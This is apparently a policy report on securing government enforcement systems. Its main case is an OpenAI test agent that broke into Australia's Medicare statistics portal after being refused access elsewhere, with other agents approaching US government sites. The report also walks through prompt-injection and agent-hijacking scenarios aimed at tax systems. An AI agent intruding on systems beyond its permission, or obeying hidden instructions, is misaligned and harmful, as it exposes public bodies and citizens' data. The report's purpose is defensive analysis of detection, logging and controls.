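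Flock says that when officers search without a complete plate number, they do so within a week more than 90% of the time. This supports the shorter period for those searches, but it does not show how often detectives need older records of a known plate. The California Police Chiefs Association opposed even a 30-day limit, because victims of sexual assault, domestic violence and trafficking may not report a crime immediately. Flock's answer is Evidence Mode, which lets detectives preserve particular records for an active case. They have to identify those records before the system deletes them, so it does not help with a crime reported after eight days.

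The American Civil Liberties Union, which would prefer a 48-hour retention limit, worries that if searches cause the system to preserve data, large amounts could remain for longer than seven days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026). Agencies could limit this by having a supervisor approve each preserved record and by deleting the record when the case closes.

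None of these limits should apply to the search log. If Indianapolis had deleted log entries after seven days, a reviewer would have found at most about 84 of the 3,759 searches. Misuse can also continue, or go uncharged, for more than a year. The Florida officer's searches ran from September 2024 to June 2026, and the Indianapolis charges came about 17 months after the last search for the ex-wife's plate. According to *The Spread of Flock Surveillance* (Have I Been Flocked, 2026), released logs on the site go back to December 2021, so an agency can delete images after a week and still keep the log for several years.

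A log kept that long needs protection because it shows whom the police have been looking for. Some departments released logs without removing the plate numbers, which exposed millions of searched vehicles and many active investigations, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. Flock responded by limiting what the public can obtain through records requests. That protects investigations, but the Milwaukee woman discovered the searches only because she could look up her own plate. Agencies could let registered owners ask whether anyone has searched for their vehicle, and delay the answer while a genuine investigation is open. Someone outside the department should decide which investigations are genuine, since Dale would otherwise have a reason to keep his open.

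## AI agents in Australian and US government systems: detecting and investigating an intrusion

People made all the improper searches in the Flock logs, even those logged under the wrong name. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI says it did not intend the agent to break in. The agency that runs the website found out almost three months later, from an email OpenAI sent.

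The website provides health statistics. It and the US government sites that OpenAI's agents also approached are ordinary data services, and none is known to be an AI system. They matter for enforcement because government models use data from services like these. For example, the invented tax authority might compare the roofer's spending on materials with the average for roofers from a public statistics service. He claims 45% of his turnover when the average is 30%, and the gap raises his risk score. An intruder who changed the average to 44% would make his return look normal without touching the return or the model.

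### From the intrusion to the announcement

Services Australia runs welfare payments and Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States).

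OpenAI noticed the intrusion in August while reviewing old agent activity, a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The email reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay as 84 days, counting from 18 June, but it is 83 days when both dates are in Australian time.

| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
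|---|---|---|
| Intrusion until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI's record until its email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email until the agency took the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| Portal offline until the public announcement | 15 to 24 September | 9 |

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia then took almost 36 hours to find OpenAI's message, which had gone to a public mailbox for security tips that staff checked once a day. Sending such messages straight to the agency's 24-hour security centre would be an easy improvement.

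### What the agents reached

The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI added in its email that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. The portal was separate from the rest of Medicare's systems, which probably limited the harm. White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network.

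OpenAI also disclosed activity on US government sites in September. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) names the Census Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and the Department of Education. The Census Bureau and the SEC publish large amounts of public data, so access alone does not show that an agent got past a restriction. The attempt to hack the Department of Education's website may not have succeeded.

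| Site | What OpenAI's agents did | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | Broke in and read non-public files | No sign that personal data leaked |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Failed to get non-public data | None known |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victorian health department | Viewed public information | None known |
| US Census Bureau and SEC | Accessed data | None confirmed |
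| US Department of Education | Tried to hack the website | None confirmed |

The Australian list may be incomplete. The government named four sites in September, but in October OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five.

### Why the agency did not notice

No Services Australia system is known to have raised an alert during the June intrusion. Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*. On 18 September, Services Australia staff were still reviewing logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. What those logs recorded on the morning of the intrusion is not public.

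The intrusion probably left detectable signs, since by Albanese's account the agent was refused several times before it found a way in. But a public website also refuses many harmless requests, so an alert for each one would be useless. Suppose a portal refuses 2,000 requests a day, mostly because of mistyped addresses and search-engine software. An alert for any visitor with 50 refusals in an hour might go off three or four times a day, which one analyst could handle. The alert would miss an agent that spread its attempts over a week.

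The agent also wrote to the server, and an unexpected file is a clearer sign of intrusion than a refused request. An agency can list the files that belong on a server, with a hash of each, and have software compare the server with the list every hour. This works well on an old portal whose program files rarely change, but it would not detect an intruder who only reads data.

Closing old systems may be safer than monitoring them. In May 2026, a month before the intrusion, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warned Australian agencies that advanced AI increased the risk from legacy systems and known vulnerabilities. The Medicare portal was a legacy system, and the responsible minister has since asked for its data to be moved to the government's main open-data site.

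Services Australia could also have closed the portal sooner. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to accept short outages of internet-facing services so that staff can fix weaknesses quickly. The agency spent four days confirming OpenAI's report before it took the portal offline. If it had closed the portal on the day it read the email, a false alarm would have left researchers without some statistics for a few days. An early shutdown would be much harder to justify for a system that pays benefits.

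### The hearing and the rapid review

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed it might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, but had learned it was better to send partial information early.

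That seems right, because agency staff can preserve logs and begin a search with only the date, the name of the site and a way to recognise the agent's traffic. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and the recipient will lose a few days of work. OpenAI has already notified more than 100 organisations of incidents with its agents. It was still searching about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

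The government also commissioned a rapid review by several departments and agencies, including Services Australia itself. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public therefore still has no official explanation of why the agency missed the intrusion.

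One recommendation is that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation sets no rule or start date. Albanese has promised a new regulator and "mandatory" safeguards, including breach reporting and independent checks of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

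A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the intrusion within three days of discovering it, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the intrusion instead of 83. The first 54 days depended on how soon OpenAI reviewed its records or the agency itself noticed the intruder. A deadline also does not help when a criminal uses an agent to break in, because the criminal will not report it.

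The review also suggests legal protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. This would encourage reports, which matter because in the Medicare case only the developer's records revealed anything. But a company might avoid a penalty for a careless test by disclosing it quickly. The review also recommends that officials explore a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation into the June intrusion because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

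The government will also clarify when its own agencies must report incidents. The Australian National Audit Office rated Services Australia's management of cyber incidents only partly effective. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that the agency processed 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. A faster warning from a developer will help less if the agency is slow to act on it.

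### What investigators need to know about an agent

Two organisations each held part of the evidence of the Medicare intrusion. Services Australia could look for the requests that reached its server, but only OpenAI knew which model had sent them and what task it was working on. An agency has a better chance of collecting the full record when the agent is its own.

Suppose the tax authority uses an agent to check invoices. The agent reads a letter that contains a hidden instruction, then opens 41 taxpayers' files and contacts an unknown outside address. If it works under the account of an officer, Mira, the log will show that she opened 41 files in two minutes, and she could face an investigation for insider misuse. The Louisville log similarly recorded searches under a detective's name when someone else had made them with his password. The agent therefore needs its own identity, linked in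 the log to the person it is working for.

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent 17, working for Mira | Whether the officer or the agent acted |
| Model version | Version 4.2, with the operator's instructions of 3 March | Which other agents may behave the same way |
| Inputs | Letter 8841 | Where the hidden instruction came from |
| Tool calls | 41 files opened from 10.02 to 10.04 | Which taxpayers are affected |
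| Permissions | May read all flagged returns | Whether the agent broke a limit or had too much access |
| Outside contacts | One message to an unknown address at 10.05 | Whether data may have left |

An investigator could search the log for other agents that read letter 8841, since the roofer's adviser may have sent it for several clients. The permissions in the table show that the agent was already allowed to open the files, so the authority should narrow the agent's access as well as block the letter. To find out whether the 41 files were sent outside the authority, the investigator needs the content of the outgoing message as well as its address.

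### Views from the NIST workshop

More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed such investigations at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. NIST's report summarises their presentations and discussions, so its findings are participants' views, not test results. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes the main points.

Participants said that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent. In the example, network monitoring would show an approved program opening files it was allowed to open. They recommended also recording activity inside the AI system, including its reasoning.

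Containing an intrusion is also harder. The usual response is to disconnect the affected computer, but an agent may hold separate credentials for the case files, the email system and a company register. These would still work after the authority disconnected the computer, so anyone who had copied them could keep using them. Participants therefore wanted ways to withdraw an agent's credentials and permissions directly. This is another reason to give the agent its own identity, because the authority can then block the agent without locking Mira out.

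Evidence may be impossible to recreate, since a model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the invoice agent follows the hidden instruction in 5% of runs. If investigators give it the letter 20 times, the chance that they never see it misbehave is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

After 60 runs the chance is still about 5%. A failed attempt to reproduce an incident is therefore weak evidence that the agent was not responsible. The test may be impossible if the supplier has since replaced the model. Participants called for better preservation of evidence and detailed records of which models, data sources and outside services an agency uses.

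Participants noted that model developers, cloud companies and resellers may control much of this technical evidence. They wanted contracts to include audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and a duty to supply evidence. An agency that buys through a reseller should make sure these terms also bind the model's developer. Contracts could not have helped Services Australia, because it had not bought the agent that broke in, and only a legal duty to report would cover that case.

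NIST plans to update its guides to incident response and log management, and to set up a group on monitoring and containing AI agents. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks but would not regulate. The board would be most useful if it published its findings, unlike Australia's rapid review.

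### How much to record, and for how long

The Medicare timeline shows how long an agency may need to keep its logs. Services Australia staff were still reviewing theirs on 18 September, 91 days after the intrusion. A 90-day limit would have deleted the entries from the morning of the intrusion on 17 September, and a 30-day limit would have deleted them in July, before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. An agency that receives a report of an intrusion should immediately stop deleting logs automatically.

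Logs that record more detail and are kept longer also hold more confidential data. Suppose the tax authority's agents carry out 2,000 tasks a day and read five documents for each. A log that copies every document gains 10,000 copies a day, or 3.65 million a year. The permissions that protect each original might not apply to its copy.

If the authority keeps the original documents and logs only their reference numbers and versions, it needs to copy only what it cannot retrieve later, such as outside web pages that may change, the instructions staff typed, and everything the agent sent out. If one task in 50 involves an outside contact, the authority would copy about 40 outgoing messages a day instead of 10,000 documents.

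Records of the model's reasoning are harder to decide on, because they may contain text from any file the agent has read. They could help an investigator see when the agent began to follow the roofer's letter, but the tool calls are stronger evidence of what it did, since ordinary software records them. The authority could encrypt the reasoning, require a second official to approve each request to read it, and delete it after 180 days unless an investigation is open. Investigators of an older incident would not have the reasoning, but that seems acceptable for an agency whose files include letters from informants.

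## Security assessment in Ireland and at the US Department of Agriculture

A security assessment could have revealed several of the weaknesses described so far before they did harm. Asking who reads the search log would have revealed the gap in Indianapolis, and asking where outsiders report an intrusion would have revealed the mailbox that Services Australia checked once a day. In 2026 Ireland published a starting point for such assessments in public bodies. US agencies have a more formal procedure, but an inspection that year found that the Department of Agriculture (USDA) had skipped it for most of its AI.

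### Assets, threats and phases

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) released its assessment on 30 June 2026, along with guidelines for acting on it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI guidelines set out for public-sector adoption* (2026). NCSC-IE's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) begins by grouping the assets a public body has to protect into six classes: data, access rights, computer infrastructure (including AI models), AI agents, working processes and suppliers.

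It then describes nine threats. Prompt injection, data poisoning, model poisoning, model inversion and attacks through suppliers have all appeared in earlier cases. The other four are:

- *Model extraction*, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries. The roofer's adviser could then test draft returns on the copy without the tax authority noticing.
- *System prompt leakage*, which exposes the operator's instructions to a language model. At a tax authority these might include the signs of fraud it looks for.
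- *Excessive agency*, which means that an agent has more access or freedom than its task requires.
- *Unbounded consumption*, in which requests use up so much computing power or money that the service slows or stops.

The list does not include evasion, which is the main threat to a border gate or a tax score. NCSC-IE notes that the list is not exhaustive, and evasion may be missing because the Irish bodies it surveyed mostly reported using language models. An enforcement agency that starts from this list should add evasion to it.

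The assessment also sorts risks by when they arise. During design, a public body may fail to consider who would attack the system or to decide who is responsible for it. During development, it may use poisoned data or unchecked components. During deployment, weak access controls can expose the system to outsiders, and during maintenance, known flaws can go unrepaired. The last phase, end-of-life, is easy to neglect. For example, a tax authority that replaces its model may leave the old one, and the audit records used to train it, on an unmaintained server.

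NCSC-IE also surveyed public bodies, but only 12 of the 77 people it invited replied. Nine of the 12 said they had AI policies and some basic security controls. The share among all 77 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 65 had them, to 96%, if all of them did. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how well protected Irish public bodies are. Those who replied may also be more interested in security than those who didn't.

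The replies are more useful for identifying concerns. Eleven of the 12 respondents were concerned about *shadow AI*, the use of AI tools that the organisation has not approved. Seven planned to try new AI tools within a year, while only three planned to introduce new security controls.

### False refunds from a tax filing system

One hypothetical case in the Irish assessment is set in a tax system, where a public body uses AI agents to sort cases, apply rules and take follow-up actions. The agents run on a platform that combines a commercial language model with open-source software for controlling them.

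A criminal exploits a flaw in the platform and takes over the agents. He makes them bypass the fraud checks and switch off warnings, so that they issue false refunds on a large scale and misclassify honest returns. He also uses their connections to other systems to copy taxpayers' data. The public body loses money and has to repeat audits, and the investigation disrupts its work.

The companion guidelines, NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), are advisory and consist mainly of questions under seven principles. They broadly follow ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard (EN 304 223) with 13 principles. Neither document covers the refund case, but their controls fit its steps.

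| Step in the attack | Control in the NCSC-IE guidelines | Control in the ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal exploits a flaw in the platform | Monitor whether open-source components are still maintained | Assess outside components and test before deployment |
| The agents bypass fraud checks | Build in points where a person can intervene | Grant only the permissions the system needs |
| The agents start refunds | Name trained staff who can approve or override decisions | Build technical measures that support human oversight |
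| The agents switch off warnings | Retest after changes to the system | Log changes to instructions and settings |
| False refunds multiply | Set alerts for unusual outputs and prepare a kill switch | Analyse logs for anomalies |
| The agents copy taxpayers' data | State which data the system may not use | Protect sensitive data from unauthorised access |
| The public body investigates and recovers | Keep logs that nobody can alter, and test the return to an earlier version | Have a recovery plan and be able to restore a known good state |

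These controls may fail if they run on the platform the criminal now controls, because he could raise a refund limit or disable the kill switch. The payment system should therefore enforce the limit itself, and staff should be able to cut off the agents' access from outside the platform.

Here too, people should approve only the riskiest actions. Suppose the invented tax authority pays 3,000 refunds a day, and 4% of them, or 120, go to bank accounts it has never paid before. Checking those at five minutes each would take ten hours a day. The criminal needs the money to reach accounts he controls, so most of his false refunds would be in this group. He could avoid the check by using accounts that had already received small refunds, but he would have to prepare many of them in advance.

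The loss also depends on how quickly someone notices. Suppose the agents issue 400 false refunds an hour, averaging €900 each. The authority would lose €360,000 an hour, or €21.6 million if nobody notices for 60 hours over a weekend. It normally pays about 125 refunds an hour, so an alert set at 250 would catch the attack within the first hour.

A more careful criminal would issue only 50 payments an hour to stay below the alert, and would still take about €7.6 million in a week. However, this would add as many as 1,200 payments a day to the officers' usual queue of 120, which they would surely notice.

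The ETSI standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Operators *shall* limit permissions and log what the system and its users do. They *should* analyse the logs, use independent security testers and be able to restore a known good state. An authority could therefore meet every requirement on logging without reading the log. Indianapolis missed thousands of improper searches because it did not read its log. A public body that adopts the standard should make log analysis compulsory in its own rules.

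### How a US system gets authorization to operate

US federal agencies generally follow the Risk Management Framework, a procedure from NIST. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, list its seven steps. Suppose an invented US food agency wants to use a model that ranks meat plants for inspection:

1. **Prepare.** The agency assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk it will tolerate.
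2. **Categorise.** It judges how much harm would follow if someone read, changed or blocked the system's data. A changed ranking could spare a dirty plant from inspection, so the agency treats changes as the most serious problem.
3. **Select.** It chooses controls from NIST's catalogue, known as SP 800-53, and adapts them to the system.
4. **Implement.** Engineers put the controls in place.
5. **Assess.** Assessors check whether the controls work and report what they find. The agency then lists the remaining repairs, with dates.
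6. **Authorise.** A senior official reviews the evidence and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
7. **Monitor.** Staff keep checking the system while it is in use.

The signed decision in the sixth step is the *authorization to operate*. The official may sign while repairs are outstanding, so an authorized system can still have weaknesses. Repairs can stall, as they did on the IRS data platform. The main benefit of the procedure is that someone with authority has to look at the evidence and take responsibility for the risk.

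### What AI adds to the assessment

An assessor used to ordinary software would check who can log in to the food agency's server, but might not ask who can replace the model file or where the old inspection records came from. Kressel and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, wrote SAFE-AI to help assessors with such questions. It divides a system into its environment, software platform, models and data, and identifies 100 controls in NIST's catalogue that AI may affect. For each threat, it suggests controls and describes the remaining risk.

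SAFE-AI also covers systems in which a cloud supplier provides the model. The agency and the supplier share many controls in these systems, and the assessor must establish who is responsible for each part. For example, the supplier might protect the computers that run the meat-plant model, while the agency decides which employees can see the rankings. If this division is unclear, each could assume that the other is reading the logs.

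The ETSI standard requires a full inventory of AI assets, including how they depend on each other. The Irish guidelines extend this to datasets, instructions, software versions and the people responsible for them. If researchers find a flaw in a software library that the meat-plant model uses, the food agency can look up every affected system in the inventory in minutes, instead of asking each office, some of which may not know what their supplier installed.

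**Adversarial tests.** Adversarial testers try to make a system fail, for instance by changing a plant's temperature records to lower its position in the ranking. The Irish guidelines ask whether the organisation set its pass criteria before the tests began. This is sensible because a team that has already promised a launch date may be tempted to accept any result.

**Reassessment after updates.** The ETSI standard recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. NCSC-IE gives the example of a US eating disorders charity that suspended its chatbot in 2023, after an update to generative AI led it to give harmful dieting advice. NCSC-IE attributes this partly to insufficient testing after the update.

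A small change to a setting, such as raising the tax authority's threshold, can matter as much as a new model. The ETSI standard also requires developers and operators to consider the security risks of new or updated settings.

Suppliers can also change settings. In one NCSC-IE worked example, a department checks every month that no update has reversed its choice to keep its data out of model training. A full reassessment each month would be impractical if it took six weeks. The department could instead repeat a fixed set of tests after each update, add a few new attacks, and reserve the full assessment for major changes.

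Kressel and colleagues change only the prepare, select and assess steps of the US procedure and regard the others as largely unaffected. That seems too optimistic for the monitoring step. Monitoring an ordinary server means looking for intruders and faults, but a risk model can also become less accurate when plants change their behaviour. The ETSI standard recommends monitoring for such changes.

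### NIST's overlays and the rules for high-impact AI

NIST is preparing its own advice as *overlays*, each of which adapts its catalogue of controls to a particular kind of system. Waters (2025), in *NIST's New AI Security Controls*, reported in August 2025 that the initial proposal covered generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and secure development.

The overlay for predictive AI will matter most for risk scores. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) is a January discussion draft of that overlay, which NIST planned to incorporate into two formal reports. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents.

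In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, issued separate rules for *high-impact* AI in memorandum M-25-21. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, an inspection report by the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), summarises them. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect, for example on someone's access to government services. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum practices to such AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring.

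An agency should treat a risk-scoring model as high-impact when officers see only the files it flags. If the food agency's inspectors visit the top 50 plants on the model's list, its ranking effectively determines which plants they visit, even if each inspector reaches an independent judgement on arrival. The agency could argue that the score is not a principal basis for any decision because an officer reads the file before acting, but that argument is weak when the model has already selected the files.

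### The Agriculture Department's 82 uses of AI

The inspectors worked from July 2025 to March 2026 and published their findings in May. They examined all 82 AI uses that the department had listed as operational in its 2024 inventory, because the 2025 inventory did not appear until January 2026. They interviewed officials, compared the department's policies with federal rules, and checked which uses had an authorization to operate.

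Of the 82 AI uses, 73 had gone into operation without an authorization and were missing from the system in which the department records its security assessments. Two of the nine authorized uses lacked required documents in that system, so only seven of the 82, or about 9%, had both an authorization and the documents to support it. The department's own rules have required authorizations since at least 2014. The inspectors concluded that the department had put introducing AI ahead of security and governance.

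The inspectors also selected eight uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions and asked how the department had classified them. The department's IT office had not carried out or documented the required reviews. The eight were not a random sample, so the result does not give a rate for all 82 uses. It is still worrying, because the inspectors had looked for the cases where a review would matter most.

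The department had met four of the seven OMB requirements that the inspectors checked. It had appointed a chief AI officer, written a compliance plan, released an AI strategy and published its inventory. It had not updated its policies, written a policy for generative AI, or introduced the minimum practices for high-impact AI.

The true number of AI uses may be higher than 82. The department compiles its inventory by asking the people responsible for AI uses to report them once a year, and the inspectors could not verify that the list was complete. Someone who does not realise that a software update has added AI would not report it.

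A missing authorization shows that the department has not formally assessed a system's risk, not that the system has been breached. The inspectors reported no break-ins. Some of the 73 uses may be harmless, and others may run on cloud services that have passed a separate federal assessment. Most are probably not enforcement tools, since much of the department's work is farm support, food aid, research and forestry. The report does not sort them by purpose, so a program that summarises research papers and one that chooses which shops to investigate would each count as one use.

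The department agreed with all four recommendations on 7 May 2026.

| Commitment | Due date | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| A checklist to identify AI in all IT purchases | 30 June 2026 | Staff can start using a free tool without buying anything |
| An impact assessment form for every AI use | 30 September 2026 | An owner may understate the impact |
| A review of IT policies, with updates where needed | 31 December 2026 | Staff may not follow the new policies |
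| A process for reviewing authorizations when a system introduces AI | 31 December 2026 | It sets no date for authorising the 73 uses |

The first two dates have passed, but no known public follow-up confirms that the department met them. The inspector general's office has accepted the plans, but this does not confirm that the work is complete. In March 2026 the department was also considering a contract for outside testing, a way to mark in its security records which systems use AI, and a handbook of AI controls. None had a final date.

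The last gap in the table is the most serious. The department promised to review systems that already have an authorization and new ones that need it, but this does not clearly cover systems already running without one. If each assessment took six weeks, two teams would need 219 weeks, or more than four years, to assess all 73. If ten of the uses influence decisions about people, the teams could assess those first in 30 weeks. The department could suspend any uses that look dangerous in the meantime.

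### What a clean test proves

Suppose the tax authority tests its invoice agent with 300 letters that contain hidden instructions, and the agent follows none of them. If p is the true share of such letters that would fool it, the chance of a clean result in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the failure rate p were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The authority can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n clean trials, this limit is approximately 3 / n.

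Even a failure rate near the limit would give a persistent attacker good odds of success. The table assumes that the attacker sends 200 letters like those in the test.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that at least one of 200 letters works at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |

The authority would need about 11,700 trials without a failure to bring the last figure below 5%. The true failure rate may be far below the limit, but the test cannot show this.

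The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. If the testers wrote ten different letters and reworded each one 30 times, the 300 results may be little more informative than ten would be. The upper limit for ten clean trials is about 26%. A test report should therefore state how many different methods the testers tried, as well as how many trials they ran.

Random testing can miss letters that an attacker would find by trial and error. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 possible letters would fool the agent. A random sample of 300 would miss all 20 about 55% of the time, so the agent would probably pass. An attacker starts with a letter that almost works, changes a phrase, watches the response and tries again. Once he finds one of the 20, he can send it repeatedly, so the 0.2% failure rate across all letters is almost useless for estimating his chance of success.

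Testers can imitate such an attacker if they know how the defences work and have time to adapt. The authority should record how long they tried and what they knew. If testers who had never seen the system fail to break in after two days, that is much weaker evidence of security than if a team with full access fails after two months. The official who signs the authorization needs this information to judge how much risk remains.

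Even a strong test leaves some risk. The ETSI standard warns that AI systems remain riskier after controls are in place, and Kressel and colleagues note that poisoning may go undetected despite careful monitoring and testing. For example, if an employee had falsified past inspection results, the meat-plant model could learn from them and then pass a test that compared its rankings with those same results.

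The authority can get firmer evidence by testing what happens after the agent fails. Testers take control of the agent, as the criminal did in the Irish example, and order a refund to a new bank account. The payment system should hold the refund until an officer approves it. The testers then try to change the limit, split the payment into smaller ones and reuse an old approval. These tests can still miss a programming error, but they don't require testers to predict every letter that might fool the agent.

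## What EU law requires: robustness, redundancy and logs

The Irish guidelines are voluntary, but the EU's 2024 AI Act will make some of the same measures compulsory from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI systems that the Act classes as *high-risk*, including many that police, migration and benefits authorities use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties by 16 months, but did not rewrite the articles on security and logging. Police must also follow the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which already requires logs of who looks at their databases.

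### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. In policing, they include assessing how likely a person is to offend, judging the reliability of evidence, and profiling people during an investigation. In migration, they include assessing the risk a traveller poses and helping officials decide asylum and visa applications. The list also includes *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically by comparing their faces with a database.

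The table applies the list to systems like those in the earlier cases.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police search for an unknown face from a street camera | Yes | It is remote biometric identification |
| Score for the risk that a visitor will stay illegally | Yes | Annex III covers risks of irregular migration |
| Model that helps decide who loses a benefit | Yes | Annex III covers granting, reducing and revoking essential benefits |
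| Model that picks benefit recipients for an interview | Arguable | The interview, not the model, decides the benefit |
| Border gate that compares a traveller with her passport | Probably not | The Act exempts one-to-one checks of identity and checks of travel documents |
| Plate reader that only matches number plates | Probably not | A number plate is not biometric data |
| Software that flags fishing vessels | Probably not | It assesses vessels, not people |
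| Score that picks tax returns for an ordinary audit | No | The Act does not treat administrative tax work as law enforcement |

Rotterdam's fraud model belongs in the fourth row. The Act probably covers it, because the purpose of the interviews is to find out whether someone is still eligible. A city could argue that such a model only decides whom to talk to, and Rotterdam did call its interviews routine checks. The Act's exception for systems that only prepare a human decision does not apply to systems that profile people, as a personal risk score does.

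Tax and customs authorities have a clearer exemption. Under the Act's preamble, systems for their administrative proceedings do not count as law enforcement systems, and no other entry in Annex III obviously covers them. The roofer's score of 84 is therefore outside the high-risk rules if it leads to an ordinary audit. That could change if the authority's criminal investigators used the same model to profile suspects. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, defines law enforcement authorities to include any public authority competent to investigate criminal offences.

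The classification depends on the *intended purpose*, which the provider states. A tax authority that builds its own model could describe it as an audit tool even if many of the audits it prompts end in prosecution. A regulator should therefore look at what happened to the flagged cases as well as the stated purpose.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. It bans some uses, such as predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of them. That ban has applied since February 2025.

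### Who has to comply

The *provider* develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. A police force that buys a face search system from a company is the deployer, and the company is the provider. Rotterdam would probably have been both, because Accenture first built the model but the city ran it as its own.

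A deployer can become the provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by giving another system a high-risk purpose. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly stated that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. A company could put that statement in every contract, so an agency should check for it before adapting a general tool to police work.

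### Accuracy, robustness and redundancy in Article 15

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum level. Rotterdam might have argued that its weak model was accurate enough for choosing whom to interview.

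*Robustness* means that the system withstands errors, faults and inconsistencies. A provider may achieve it through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A backup plan keeps the work going after a failure, for example by having analysts search satellite images by eye. A fail-safe plan limits the harm from a failure, for example by sending travellers to an officer when a border gate's software stops.

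The word "may" makes redundancy optional. A provider could rely on better testing or error handling. Article 15 also does not require a second detector to fail independently of the first. Radar was useful against captains who switched off their AIS because it worked independently of AIS. An agency that wants an independent check would need to specify it when it buys the system.

Providers of systems that continue to learn in use must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This covers the worry about SyRI that searching problem districts harder could produce the evidence for searching them again. The requirement applies only to such systems, so it may not apply to a model that an agency retrains once a year from the same records.

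### Attacks that Article 15 names

A system must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, the provider must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks specific to AI. The table shows the main types of attack.

| Attack named in the Act | Example | What the Act leaves open |
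|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An employee relabels old tax cases as clean | How to verify past records |
| Model poisoning | A supplier passes on a tampered pre-trained component | How far back to trace components |
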